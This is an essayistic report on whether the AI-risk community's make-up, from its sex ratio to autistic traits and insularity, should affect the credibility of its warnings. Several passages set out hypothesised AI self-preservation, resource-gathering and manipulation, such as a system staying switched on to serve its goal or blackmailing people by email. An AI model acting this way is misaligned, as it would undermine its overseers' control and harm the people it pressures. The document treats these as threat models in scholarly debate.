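# Whether the make-up of the AI-risk community affects the credibility of its arguments

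## The people, the terms and the question

For more than two decades, a growing number of people have warned that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Many of them speak of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some critics answer the argument itself, while others point to the people who make it, who are mostly men, mostly technical, from a few overlapping circles and, by their own account, often neurodivergent. Whether facts like these should make anyone believe the warnings less, or more, is a question about evidence. It is easy to get confused about, partly because the people in question are not one group.

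### Who the people are

"AI-risk community" is a loose name for the people and organisations that work on or campaign about the danger that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. It covers at least five groups, and what is true of one may not be true of the others.

The rationalists are the network around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded for essays on how to reason better. Much early argument about AI risk took place there, but many rationalists have never worked on AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many effective altruists care mainly about malaria or farm animals, but EA has been a major source of money and staff for AI-risk work, partly because of longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the far future.

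Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and they share this work rather than a set of beliefs. Many of them work at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This report treats the staff of those companies as a separate group, because anyone there who warns about AI risk also helps to build the technology. Another group is university scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who made their names with work on neural networks long before they began to warn about them. Neither has a background in LessWrong or EA.

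Outsiders tend to lump all of these together. In *AI Risks*, an opinion essay first published in the *New York Times*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) call Hinton, Bengio, effective altruists and longtermists all "doomsayers". They contrast these with "reformers", who work on harms AI causes now, such as racist policing and hiring software that marks down women's résumés. They note that many leading reformers are women, people of colour or LGBTQ, but admit that nobody has taken a census. So identity was already part of how they distinguished the two camps.

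The phrase "AI safety" is also ambiguous. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including research on bias and privacy. They also show that safety researchers often use it more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. In the broad sense, "AI safety people" are a much more varied group than the AI-risk community, so a complaint about one group does not automatically apply to the other.

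### What they believe

Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise the core argument roughly as follows. As AI systems become more capable, they will also become more agentic, meaning better able to take long sequences of actions towards distant goals without human supervision. Their goals will probably conflict with human flourishing. One reason is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources. Another is that training can already instil the wrong goal, either because designers reward something slightly different from what they want, or because a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. A capable enough system of this kind would be dangerous in its own right, even if no person intended harm.

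Nothing in that paragraph depends on who wrote it, but people do respond to that. It therefore helps to separate three questions: whether the community's make-up changes how far people believe the warnings, whether it should, and whether the argument is sound.

Psychologists can study whether the community's make-up affects its credibility by testing how listeners react to different speakers. Whether it should is a question for the theory of evidence, and no survey of listeners will settle it. Whether the arguments are sound is a question for computer science and philosophy. An answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. A listener might dismiss a speaker for a silly reason and still be right, because the speaker was wrong. Evidence that the community is mostly male, or that listeners are prejudiced against it, is not enough to show whether its arguments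 are sound.

### Checking an argument and taking someone's word

Suppose a friend looks at a restaurant bill and says the waiter has charged ten pounds too much. You can add up the figures yourself, and once you have, it makes no difference whether your friend is bad at arithmetic, mean with money or has a grudge against the waiter. But if he says the restaurant's fish made him ill last month, you have only his word, so it matters a great deal whether he exaggerates.

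Philosophers call a claim testimony when someone accepts it because another person said it, without checking the argument. The case for AI risk reaches most people as a mixture of testimony and arguments they can check themselves. Anyone can think through in an afternoon whether almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources, but hardly anyone outside the field can judge whether present training methods will produce systems with stable, long-range goals, or how soon. A researcher's numerical estimate of the chance of catastrophe is close to pure testimony for the people who hear it.

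Even a reader who can follow every step of an argument has to trust other people to bring him the best objections. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when something related to the question filters which people or arguments one sees. If only people who are worried about AI risk write about it at length, someone who carefully reads everything on the subject will still get a lopsided sample.

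The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. In their essay, Schneier and Sanders mention Elon Musk's reported views on birth rates and on who should be allowed to vote, and a reader reasonably asked in the comments what these had to do with AI risk. The essay also repeats the roboticist Rodney Brooks's point that people will see the dangers coming and have time to change course. Brooks may be wrong, but his point responds to the argument about AI risk, whereas Musk's opinions about voting do not.

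A debunking explanation traces a belief to causes that would produce it whether or not it was true. Somebody who grew up in Leeds and thinks Leeds will win the cup would think so in a good year or a bad one, so his confidence is almost no evidence of how good the team is, but it isn't evidence that Leeds will lose either. If he then produces statistics on the other sides' injuries, you have to look at the statistics. Similarly, a successful debunking explanation of the fear of AI would remove the reason to treat the fear as evidence, but it would leave the argument as strong or weak as before.

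### Too little credibility and too much

Where a hearer does rely on testimony, he has to decide how far to trust the speaker. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, gives a simple rule for this: match the credibility you grant to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. In practice hearers rarely have that evidence neatly to hand, so they fall back on stereotypes. Fricker does not condemn this across the board, since a stereotype can be reliable. (That doctors know about medicine is one, and a good one.)

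A speaker has a credibility deficit when hearers believe her less than her evidence deserves, and a credibility excess when they believe her more than it deserves. Either can come from hearers' views of her group or from a simple mistake about her. When the deficit comes from prejudice about the speaker's identity, Fricker calls it testimonial injustice. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Mayella Ewell's attacker led with the left fist, and Tom Robinson, the black defendant, has a disabled left arm. The white jury hears this and still does not believe him. Fricker reads the jurors as sincere in finding him guilty, because racial stereotypes have shaped how they hear him.

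A speaker can lose credibility without suffering an injustice in Fricker's sense. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a man on the web, finds him listed under medical sciences, and so gives little weight to what he says about moral theory. He is in fact a medical ethicist, so her mistake has lowered his credibility, but she has not wronged him. By the same standard, a listener who innocently but wrongly thinks that an AI researcher has no technical training has only made a mistake. The listener would wrong the researcher by giving them less credence out of prejudice against people with an odd manner of speaking.

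Whether too much credibility can also wrong a person is more contentious. Fricker describes an overworked family doctor whose patients credit him with specialist knowledge he lacks. She thinks this may burden him but does not insult him as a knower. She makes one exception, for someone whose privileged upbringing has inflated his self-regard for so long that he can no longer hear criticism. She also thinks credibility is unlike money, where one person's surplus may be another's shortage. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) disagrees with her general position, arguing that credibility can be finite and that excesses as well as deficits can wrong people.

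The disagreement has some practical importance for AI risk because newspapers have limited front-page space and legislators have limited time. If audiences are too ready to believe technical men from famous companies, people who warn about biased software may get less attention. Some listeners could also plausibly discount the AI-risk community for being strange while others defer to it for being clever and rich.

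Praslova (2026), in *Fair foundations*, applies Fricker's idea to neurodivergent people at work. For example, an employee says that the noise and light of an office are wearing her out, and colleagues treat this as a symptom rather than a report about the office. Praslova cites evidence of such prejudice from a survey of 195 autism researchers, in which 60% of responses contained dehumanising, objectifying or stigmatising views of autistic people. But her central cases concern people's accounts of their own experience, on which they are the best witnesses. Nobody has that kind of authority about what AI systems will do in ten years. A neurodivergent forecaster may well suffer a credibility deficit, but correcting it would only give him the credibility his evidence deserves, which could be a lot or very little.

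### Neurodivergence, autism and the AQ

A neurodivergent person has a mind that works differently from what is typical, as in autism or ADHD (attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder). The word is not a diagnosis, and people disagree about how broadly it applies. Kassiane Asasumasu, the activist who coined it, meant it to be very broad. According to *An annotated introductory reading list for neurodiversity*, her definition includes epilepsy, multiple sclerosis and cluster headaches, while other writers use the word mainly for developmental conditions such as autism and dyslexia. Praslova allows it to include anxiety and giftedness. With a definition that broad, the claim that many people who worry about AI are neurodivergent is hardly informative, because one would expect the same of any mathematics department.

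Autism is a narrower term. Robinson, Allison and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of three screening measures to support clinical decision-making*, describe it as a neurodevelopmental condition that involves difficulties in social interaction and communication, repetitive behaviour, narrow interests, trouble with unexpected change, and unusually high or low sensitivity to sights, sounds and other sensations. They put the rate at about 1 person in 36, with four autistic men for every autistic woman. If both figures are right, between 4 and 5 in every hundred people in an all-male group would be autistic, compared with just under 3 in the general population. A mostly male community should therefore have somewhat more autistic members than average because of its sex ratio alone.

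Claims about autistic traits often rest on the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, or AQ, a questionnaire that Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues introduced in *The Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ)* (2001). It has 50 statements, ten each on social skill, communication, imagination, attention to detail and switching attention. Respondents agree or disagree, for example, that they prefer a library to a party or that numbers fascinate them. Each answer in the autistic direction, however mild, earns one point, so scores run from 0 to 50.

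The 58 adults in the study who already had a diagnosis averaged 35.8, and 174 randomly chosen adults averaged 16.4. About 79% of the diagnosed adults reached the usual cut-off of 32, compared with 2.3% of the random sample. Among Cambridge students, mathematicians averaged 21.5 and computer scientists 21.1, against 16.4 for the social sciences. Only 840 of the 4,175 students who received the form returned it, so there may be a selection effect. A group of programmers will therefore probably score higher than the public, but most of them will still be far below the cut-off.

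A random member of the public who scores 32 or more on the AQ would have about an even chance of being autistic. At a rate of 1 in 36, 100 of every 3,600 people are autistic. About 79 of those 100 would score 32 or more, and so would about 80 of the other 3,500, or 2.3%. The estimate is rough because the 2.3% comes from just four people, some of whom may have been autistic themselves. Still, it shows why Baron-Cohen and colleagues insist that the AQ is "not diagnostic". When they interviewed 11 students with scores of 32 or more, 7 met the criteria for autism, but the researchers diagnosed none of them because no parent was there to describe the student's childhood and none of the 7 complained of being unhappy.

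The AQ has performed worse in a clinic. Ashwood and colleagues, in *Predicting the diagnosis of autism in adults using the Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ)*, followed 476 adults through a national assessment service, where clinicians diagnosed 73% of them with autism. AQ scores did not significantly predict who received a diagnosis. Robinson and colleagues quote figures from that study: 71% of the people with a diagnosis had scored 32 or more, compared with 65% of the people without one. This is a harsh test because everyone in the sample had already seemed possibly autistic to somebody.

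Calling a stranger autistic is not evidence that he is autistic, and it is certainly not evidence about AI. An impression from a podcast is far weaker evidence of autism than an honestly completed 50-item form, which is itself limited evidence. A proper assessment involves a trained clinician and, where possible, someone who knew the person as a child. Even then, other conditions can mask autism, and some autistic adults have learned to hide it.

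People hold four positions on how the community's make-up affects its credibility. Some critics say people in the community fear AI because of their psychology, and would fear it whether or not the danger was real. Others object that the community is too closed and uniform for its agreement to be strong evidence. Some defenders reply that outsiders and people with unusual minds were better placed to see the risk early. Others would judge the arguments on their merits, and consider who is making them only when the audience has to take something on trust.

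## The case that fear of AI comes from the psychology of those who hold it

Critics who attribute the fear of AI to psychology disagree about the cause. Some say that men imagine a machine as domineering as themselves, and some say that businessmen fear AI would use their own business methods. Others blame vanity about intelligence, a displaced religious impulse, or autism.

These claims are about people, so researchers could in principle test them by studying people. But even an accurate claim would only discredit the fear, and the danger could still be real.

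### Projecting dominance

The best-known explanation comes from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and treats the choice of goal as a separate matter. Pinker attributes history's despots and serial killers to natural selection working on one species of primate, and sees no reason why a reasoning machine should resemble them. He therefore argues that people who expect a clever machine to overthrow its masters "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He finds it telling that they never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems and with no desire to dominate anyone.

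Proponents of the argument for AI risk usually reply that it does not depend on AI wanting to dominate. They agree with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, which they call the orthogonality thesis. They worry that very different goals call for some of the same steps. A system whose only aim is to keep a hospital's operating theatres full cannot fill them once it is switched off, so staying on serves its aim, and so does getting more computing power. Proponents call these instrumental goals because they are useful for reaching other goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, argues in a footnote to its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that a system can expect to achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running.

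In the same document, MIRI responds to Pinker's "female lines" argument. MIRI suspects that human empathy and restraint depend partly on specialised features of the brain, and that a machine could be good at solving problems without them. If so, Pinker's reasoning applies to kindness as much as to aggression, because evolution gave people both and engineers would have to put either one into a machine on purpose.

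In an Alignment Forum discussion, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, admirers of Pinker's books complain that he has argued about AI for years without showing that he knows about instrumental goals. The complaint is partly fair, because in 2015 he asked rhetorically why a machine would want to disable its safeguards, and the argument from instrumental goals is an answer. But he also considered a machine that pursues one goal, such as commandeering energy, at the expense of another, such as human safety. He thought engineers would have plenty of time to prevent this because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". In a later passage, reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he added that a system that turned people into paperclips would be "artificially stupid", and that no advanced society would put it in charge. These are claims about engineering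 and about what people will choose to build. The claim about slow progress has aged badly, but none of them depends on the psychology of people who fear AI.

If the claim about projection is right, men should fear AI more than women do, and men who crave status should fear it most, at least among people who have heard the same arguments. The scenarios should also be about conquest for its own sake. That last prediction already fits poorly with the community's standard example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips rather than to dominate, though Hollywood's scenarios fit Pinker's claim better. And a man who projects his own ambitions onto machines would presumably do so whether or not the machines were dangerous.

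### Projecting the company

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang also thinks that people who fear AI are describing themselves, and in particular how their companies behave. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) argues that Silicon Valley's capitalists have created "a devil in their own image". He begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is designed to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, but Chiang thinks many technologists take it seriously because they are used to companies that act this way. Start-ups pursue growth single-mindedly and hope to crush their competitors. The imaginary AI lacks what psychologists call insight, which here means the ability to step back and ask whether one's current course is a good idea. He argues that corporations lack it too, because capitalism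 does not reward the people in charge for using their own insight.

Chiang considers the idea that technology companies stoke fear of AI to distract people from their own conduct, but he rejects it and accuses no one of lying. If the idea were right, he argues, Mark Zuckerberg would be issuing the loudest warnings, yet Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. This example weakens Chiang's own theory that people fear AI because they recognise their own methods in it. Earlier in the essay, he includes "Move fast and break things", once the motto of Zuckerberg's Facebook, in a blueprint for a civilisation-destroying machine. If his theory were right, Zuckerberg should have been among the first to worry.

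Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI risk and many other subjects, replied four weeks later on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agrees that companies and dangerous AI systems are alike, because both are optimisers that relentlessly pursue one measure of success and ignore whatever it leaves out. But he cannot see how this likeness shows that the AI systems will never exist. Fusion power stations would have a lot in common with stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible.

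He also thinks accusations of projection are far too easy to make. For example, someone could claim that Watson and Crick imagined a molecule with two intertwined strands because they worked closely as a pair. In his practice he is slow to call anything projection. He has known amateurs to suggest that a woman who said her husband hated their children was the one who hated them. They then discovered that the husband was abusing the children.

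Alexander adds that Chiang has the history wrong. The worry began with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and with Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago, and well-known scientists and philosophers endorsed it before the tycoons did. If so, the culture of Silicon Valley explains at most why people there later accepted the idea. One could test the rest of Chiang's theory by asking whether founders and investors worry more than academics who know as much about AI.

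Some of Alexander's readers complained that he had not said why an AI would be dangerous. He answered that he would do so if Chiang made an argument about AI itself. One reader pointed out that Chiang had already done so, by arguing that the notion of superintelligence is so vague that it could as easily mean a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems too abstract for humans to understand. That argument deserved an answer, and the usual one is that even such a mathematician would have instrumental goals, since it could always use more computers.

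Others thought Chiang was really writing about capitalism. On that reading, he is closer to the AI-risk community than he seems to want to be. He complains that society did nothing to align Facebook's and Amazon's goals with the public good. Companies consist of people, most of whom have consciences and all of whom can go to prison. If companies still pursue a single metric at everyone else's expense, that is some reason to expect trouble from machines, especially since the same companies are building them.

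A year before Chiang, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used a similar image in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he published on his site Idle Words. He compared believers in AI risk to nine-year-olds in a tent who wave their torches and mistake their own shadows for a monster. But he also thought that believing in a ruthless superintelligence leads people to start behaving like one. If a survey found that ruthless founders feared ruthless machines, it would therefore not show whether the fear or the ruthlessness came first.

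### Clever people and cleverness

Projection is only a small part of Cegłowski's talk, which he subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". Much of it mocks clever people's faith in intelligence. He says that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a cat carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a war against emus in the 1930s. The smartest person he ever met, he says, was a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. He also argues that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip, because a lot of what people call intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation.

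MIRI answered each of these. It argued that people are easier to handle than cats because a machine can persuade, hire or blackmail them by email, and that a machine that needed a cat in a carrier could pay someone to put it there. On the island, it argued that a data centre could run many copies of a clever system, which could share what they learned. The shortest answer is in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, an AI researcher, had complained that believers treat intelligence as a kind of superpower, with almost supernatural effects on the world. MIRI replied that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective.

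The comparison with chimpanzees answers the cat argument well. It answers the island argument less well, because humans owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to what they have learned from other humans, and an engineer alone in the jungle with no equipment would not dominate anything. The island argument therefore depends on whether machines could pool their knowledge as MIRI expects, which is a question about computers rather than about the psychology of people who fear AI.

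Cegłowski openly defends judging an idea by the people it attracts. He imagines that some people in funny robes come to your door and tell you that a UFO will visit the Earth in two years. You question them for an hour, and they convince you completely. In weighing their arguments, you have taken what he calls the inside view. If you took the outside view, you would notice the robes, the remote compound and the creepy way they all speak in unison, and conclude that they are a cult. Cegłowski thinks the outside view should make you hesitate even if you cannot find anything wrong with the arguments.

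His reason is a modest one. When he lived in Vermont in his twenties he used to drive home at night listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and he would sometimes pull over under a street light, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned that he was very easy to persuade. If you know this about yourself, the fact that someone has persuaded you is weak evidence that he is right, and it gets weaker the better he is at arguing. (Cegłowski credits this thought to an essay by Scott Alexander, the same man who later took the other side against Chiang.)

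MIRI accepts that a cranky appearance counts against an idea at first, but holds that "argument screens off evidence from authority", so once you have heard someone's reasons, their appearance should make little further difference. You can insult a clown who says that 2+2=4 as easily as one who says that 2+2=5, but showing that a claim implies 0=1 works only against the second. Many people had wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost.

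This is right for people who can check the reasons. But Cegłowski has in mind people who can't, or who wrongly think they can, and telling them to look at the argument does not help them much. In his opening example, physicists asked before the first atomic bomb test whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Nobody needed to inquire into the physicists' personalities, because they understood the nuclear reactions well enough to work out the answer. Cegłowski saw no such calculation for superintelligence. He called AI risk string theory for programmers, "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology".

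Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) returned to the talk almost ten years later and quoted that line without its last four words. The omitted words matter because researchers can now train a system and check whether it has learned the wrong goal. Such experiments cannot settle what a superintelligence would do, but they give a doubtful listener something to examine besides the people making the argument.

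Cegłowski's theory implies that, among people who have heard the same arguments, the cleverest should be persuaded most often. This pattern would be hard to interpret, because it would also appear if the arguments were sound but difficult to follow. A better test would be whether the same people have also believed other far-fetched ideas that turned out to be false.

### A substitute for religion

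Cegłowski calls belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". He says believers imagine building something omnipotent and omniscient that will either save them or have them at its mercy, and that they feel they must act now and need money. He counts four ways superintelligence could make people immortal, the last of which requires that everyone already lives in a simulation whose operator keeps backups.

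The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made the comparison earlier, in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). Early Jews and Christians who felt alienated from the world hoped that God would end history, make a new world and resurrect people in glorious new bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in popular science books about robotics and AI, with evolution in place of God and minds uploaded into machines in place of the resurrection. But the writers he describes look forward to this future, so his theory needs some adjustment before it can explain people who fear AI.

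Chollet at least applies the comparison to both camps. According to The Decoder, he says that "AI doomers" and "singularitarians", who expect AI to transform life beyond recognition, are similar end-times cults. He hears from people who have stopped saving for retirement, some because they expect AI to kill them within 20 years and others because they expect it to make everyone rich.

MIRI replies that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that one has to look at the arguments and results to tell them apart. A real threat of extinction would also produce urgency, appeals for money and talk of the end of the world, so none of these can distinguish a true alarm from a false one. A real threat would not in itself explain promises of immortality, but the argument that a system with the wrong goals would be dangerous does not depend on those promises. Wishful thinking also explains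 hope much better than it explains fear, so the comparison with religion weakens the optimists' case more.

A stronger version of the argument relies on past predictions rather than theology. Everyone who predicted that the world would have ended by now was wrong. The editor's introduction to Pinker's later essay in the collection *Possible Minds* lists earlier scares, from Pandora and Frankenstein to the population bomb and the Y2K bug. The list leaves out warnings that came true, and it could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Still, a long run of false alarms is a fair reason to start out sceptical.

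The comparison with religion can also be tested against behaviour. The news site PsyPost reports that, in a study by Billet and colleagues, people who expected a divinely ordained end of the world were less willing to support measures meant to stop it. If fear of AI works like belief in a prophecy, the people who fear it most should be fatalists. Chollet's correspondents without pensions may be, but alignment researchers plainly are not, since they work to prevent the catastrophe. In this they are more like people who worry about the climate. Fatalism is an imperfect marker of such belief, however, because people who viewed the end of the world positively were more supportive of extreme action against global threats, a result that puzzled Billet and colleagues.

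### Autistic traits

The claim that autistic people are drawn to AI doom has no clear author. Anonymous forum commenters say that "doomerism" appeals to people with autistic traits because they think in black and white, cannot bear uncertainty and leap to the worst case. A LessWrong post, *Paranoia, cognitive biases and catastrophic thought patterns*, makes a similar argument about paranoia. It attributes extreme fear of AI to a strong need for control and a low tolerance of uncertainty, and likens that fear to persecutory delusions. Like Pinker's account, this one fits people who imagine a malevolent machine much better than people who worry about instrumental goals.

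The forum version uses vocabulary found in some real research. PsyPost's *People with autistic traits tend to have higher intolerance of uncertainty* (2023) reports that the psychologists Noi Suzuki and Masahiro Hirai linked autistic traits, by way of intolerance of uncertainty, to dichotomous thinking, the habit of sorting everything into good or bad with nothing in between. Shi and Hirai (2024), in *Autistic traits linked to anxiety and dichotomous thinking*, gave five questionnaires, including the AQ, to a non-clinical sample and linked autistic traits to anxiety as well. These studies are about anxiety and styles of thinking, and forum users extended the findings to AI themselves.

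Black-and-white thinking and an inability to tolerate uncertainty might explain why someone is certain about AI, but not why he is certain of doom. A person with either trait could find the same relief in believing that AI is harmless. If these traits shape people's views of AI, people who have them should give odds of catastrophe close to 0 or 100%, and there should be extreme optimists among them as well as extreme pessimists.

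Intolerance of uncertainty may also make people think harder. *Intolerance of Uncertainty Mediates the Relationship Between Autistic Traits and a Propensity for Deliberation* (2025) links it to slow, deliberate reasoning rather than quick intuition. Such reasoning could protect people from mistakes or lead them into more elaborate ones. *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis* (2026) offers some evidence for the second possibility. It suggests that a preference for systematic thinking can make people more susceptible to conspiracy theories and less receptive to counterevidence. One group of participants with strong autistic traits reasoned well about science but still endorsed conspiracy theories. This is probably the best support for the forum claim, although the argument for AI risk, unlike a conspiracy theory, doesn't depend on there being conspirators.

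Some versions of the claim attribute the fear partly to trouble with reading other minds, and these are the weakest. Cegłowski quotes Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who said that the mostly male, mostly white "kids" building AI were "more comfortable talking to computers than to human beings". Ito was explaining why they expected machines to sort out politics for everyone, which is the opposite of fear, and he was not talking about autism in that passage. *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020), an op-ed in the Los Angeles Times, traces the fear to a general human habit of seeing a mind and a will in the machine and then expecting it to rebel. If that is correct, people who are slow to see minds around them should fear AI less than others do.

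A proper test would compare people who know the same amount about AI. The computer scientists in the Cambridge study scored higher on the AQ than the social scientists, but computer scientists presumably also hear more about AI, so AQ scores and worry could rise together in a survey even if autistic traits had no effect on anyone's fears. If researchers controlled for knowledge and still found that autistic programmers worried more than their colleagues, studying the programmers could not show whether the autistic ones were overreacting or the others were too relaxed.

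## The case that the community is too closed and too uniform to be trusted

Some critics say that the AI-risk community is so closed, and its members so alike, that their agreement should not impress outsiders much. The members might agree for poor reasons, such as having read the same few books, lived in the same few cities and relied on the same few funders. This complaint applies even if their psychology is ordinary, and it is easier to check than a theory about psychology because grants, co-authorships and job histories are often public.

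### A field with its own way of producing knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and four colleagues made the academic version of the case in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is the set of habits a group of researchers uses to produce knowledge and decide what counts as knowledge. Particle physicists and molecular biologists both do experiments, for example, but have different epistemic cultures. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single community, which sustains itself through how it recruits and does research.

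Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues began in 2022 by tracing the community's funding. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says that they looked early on at the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and at 80,000 Hours, a careers website for effective altruists. The people they found had mostly studied computing, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some philosophers and physicists, and tended to read the same books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The group then analysed four channels through which the community develops and passes on its ideas. Princeton CITP, the technology-policy centre where they worked, lists them in its notice of a talk by Ahmed as career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

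The study covers only one community in depth, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than, say, development economics. But each channel could plausibly increase agreement without increasing accuracy.

Career choices can make the AI-safety field more uniform. Suppose a hundred students read *Superintelligence* and thirty find it convincing. Those thirty apply for fellowships, post on the forums and take jobs in AI safety. The other seventy go into other fields, and hardly any of them publish an essay explaining why they weren't convinced. A few years later, almost everyone in AI safety agrees that AI is dangerous, although most of the people who considered the argument rejected it and nobody has changed their mind.

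Recruiters may strengthen the effect. *Why field builders need more skin in the game*, a LessWrong post, says that people who want the field to grow usually reason that bringing in "two other people like me" doubles their impact. Recruits who resemble their recruiter will tend to find the same arguments persuasive and the same objections silly. Ahmed also met people in EA-branded clothes who told her they didn't really identify as effective altruists but liked the community. Someone like that could lose friends by disagreeing, and perhaps a job.

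Every field filters its recruits to some extent. People don't become geologists if they doubt continental drift, or astrologers if they doubt astrology. Agreement among insiders is therefore weak evidence in both fields, and a geologist who wanted to convince an outsider would present physical evidence.

Forecasts are harder to check against evidence. It will take a long time to test a forecast that gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2050. Meanwhile, other forecasters see that number and adjust their own towards it, and a reader who sees twenty similar estimates may mistake them for twenty separate judgements. Ahmed adds that the community has set up its own polling organisations, whose figures then reach journalists and policymakers. Some predictions can be tested sooner. In 2024 she wondered what people who expected disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when that period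 ended, between 2027 and 2029.

Hiring can also affect forecasts. After several people from one forecasting organisation became involved in a new AI start-up, the forum user casebash wrote in *casebash's Shortform* that such organisations would need to be more careful about whom they hired. casebash accepted that employing people with different views counters bias, but thought organisations benefit only if the less worried employees do not use what they learn to cash in on the AI boom. That is a reasonable condition, but if employers applied it by avoiding people who seemed insufficiently worried, the average forecast would become gloomier without any new evidence about AI.

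Ahmed says that much of the community's research first appears on web forums without peer review, and that people build on each other's work very quickly because everyone feels the matter is urgent. One writer's tentative assumption can become the next writer's premise, and a third can then cite both, so a newcomer finds three sources that all rest on the same guess.

Prize competitions could narrow opinion because the sponsor chooses the question and the judges, so entrants who want the money have a reason to write what the judges will respect. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with EA, seems to have avoided this in at least one contest, which gave prizes for essays about AI timelines and risk. Its judges said they had sometimes liked an entry because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected. They also admitted that another panel could reasonably have chosen differently.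 One entry they honoured, "'Dissolving' AI Risk", had a title unlikely to please judges who were worried about that risk.

### Looking harder for one side's arguments

The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who knows the community from the inside, thinks that people seek out and spread arguments that AI is an existential risk more than they do counterarguments.

Suppose there are ten good arguments for AI risk and ten against, all undiscovered. Over twenty years, the side arguing for risk pays clever people to look, and they find nine. A few professors on the other side look in their spare time and find three. A reader who weighs everything in print with perfect fairness will conclude that the case for risk is much stronger, although the two are equal. This can happen even if every published argument is good. Reading more of the literature won't correct the mistake, so the reader has to consider how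 hard anyone has looked for the seven missing arguments against.

Outside the community, AI companies presumably have a strong reason to look for a conclusive argument that their products will never endanger anyone, and they can afford to hire people to search for it. A former OpenAI researcher told the newsletter Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. So readers of the forums probably see too many arguments for risk, but society as a whole may not. Several of the companies say they are worried too, which slightly weakens this reply.

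Another insider, aog, writes in *aog's Shortform* that views on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) are "suspiciously correlated", as though they had spread through friends and popular writing rather than through independent reasoning. But aog thinks this is true of most subjects, because few people can work out a view of the world alone and good new ideas often need a scene to develop in. Such a scene may produce better arguments, but it also makes the number of people who accept them weaker evidence that they are right.

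The forum post *Against EA Community Received Wisdom on Practical Sociological Questions* goes further and criticises what effective altruists believe about practical questions such as peer review and the value of experience. It also questions whether they should defer to a consensus among themselves on these questions. Its author does technical AI safety research, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and evidently thinks, rightly, that someone can take the danger seriously and still distrust the community's habits.

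### The distance from universities

Much AI safety research takes place outside universities, which might have supplied the missing critics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field, partly because academics did not want it, built its own training programmes, funders and places to publish. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics regarded the people working on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares the suspicion to what you feel about someone trying to recruit you to their religion.

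When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual venues, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to. The first reason is the most worrying, because an outsider is often best placed to spot a mistake that colleagues share.

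Transformer also describes close ties between funders and researchers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to work on transformative AI since January 2024. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has also hired people from AI companies and EA-linked funders. Transformer's sources think people generally handle these conflicts of interest in good faith, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a grant-giver's friend was the best person for a grant.

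Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the same circle pays for some of the criticism. Elsewhere on Transformer's site, a lawyer complains that researchers' plans for doing good often follow a particular funder's logic, and that funder may want a certain number of people to switch to full-time work on AI safety. The lawyer also worries that researchers who count on one law, or one change at a big company, may find it harder to judge whether their work has any effect.

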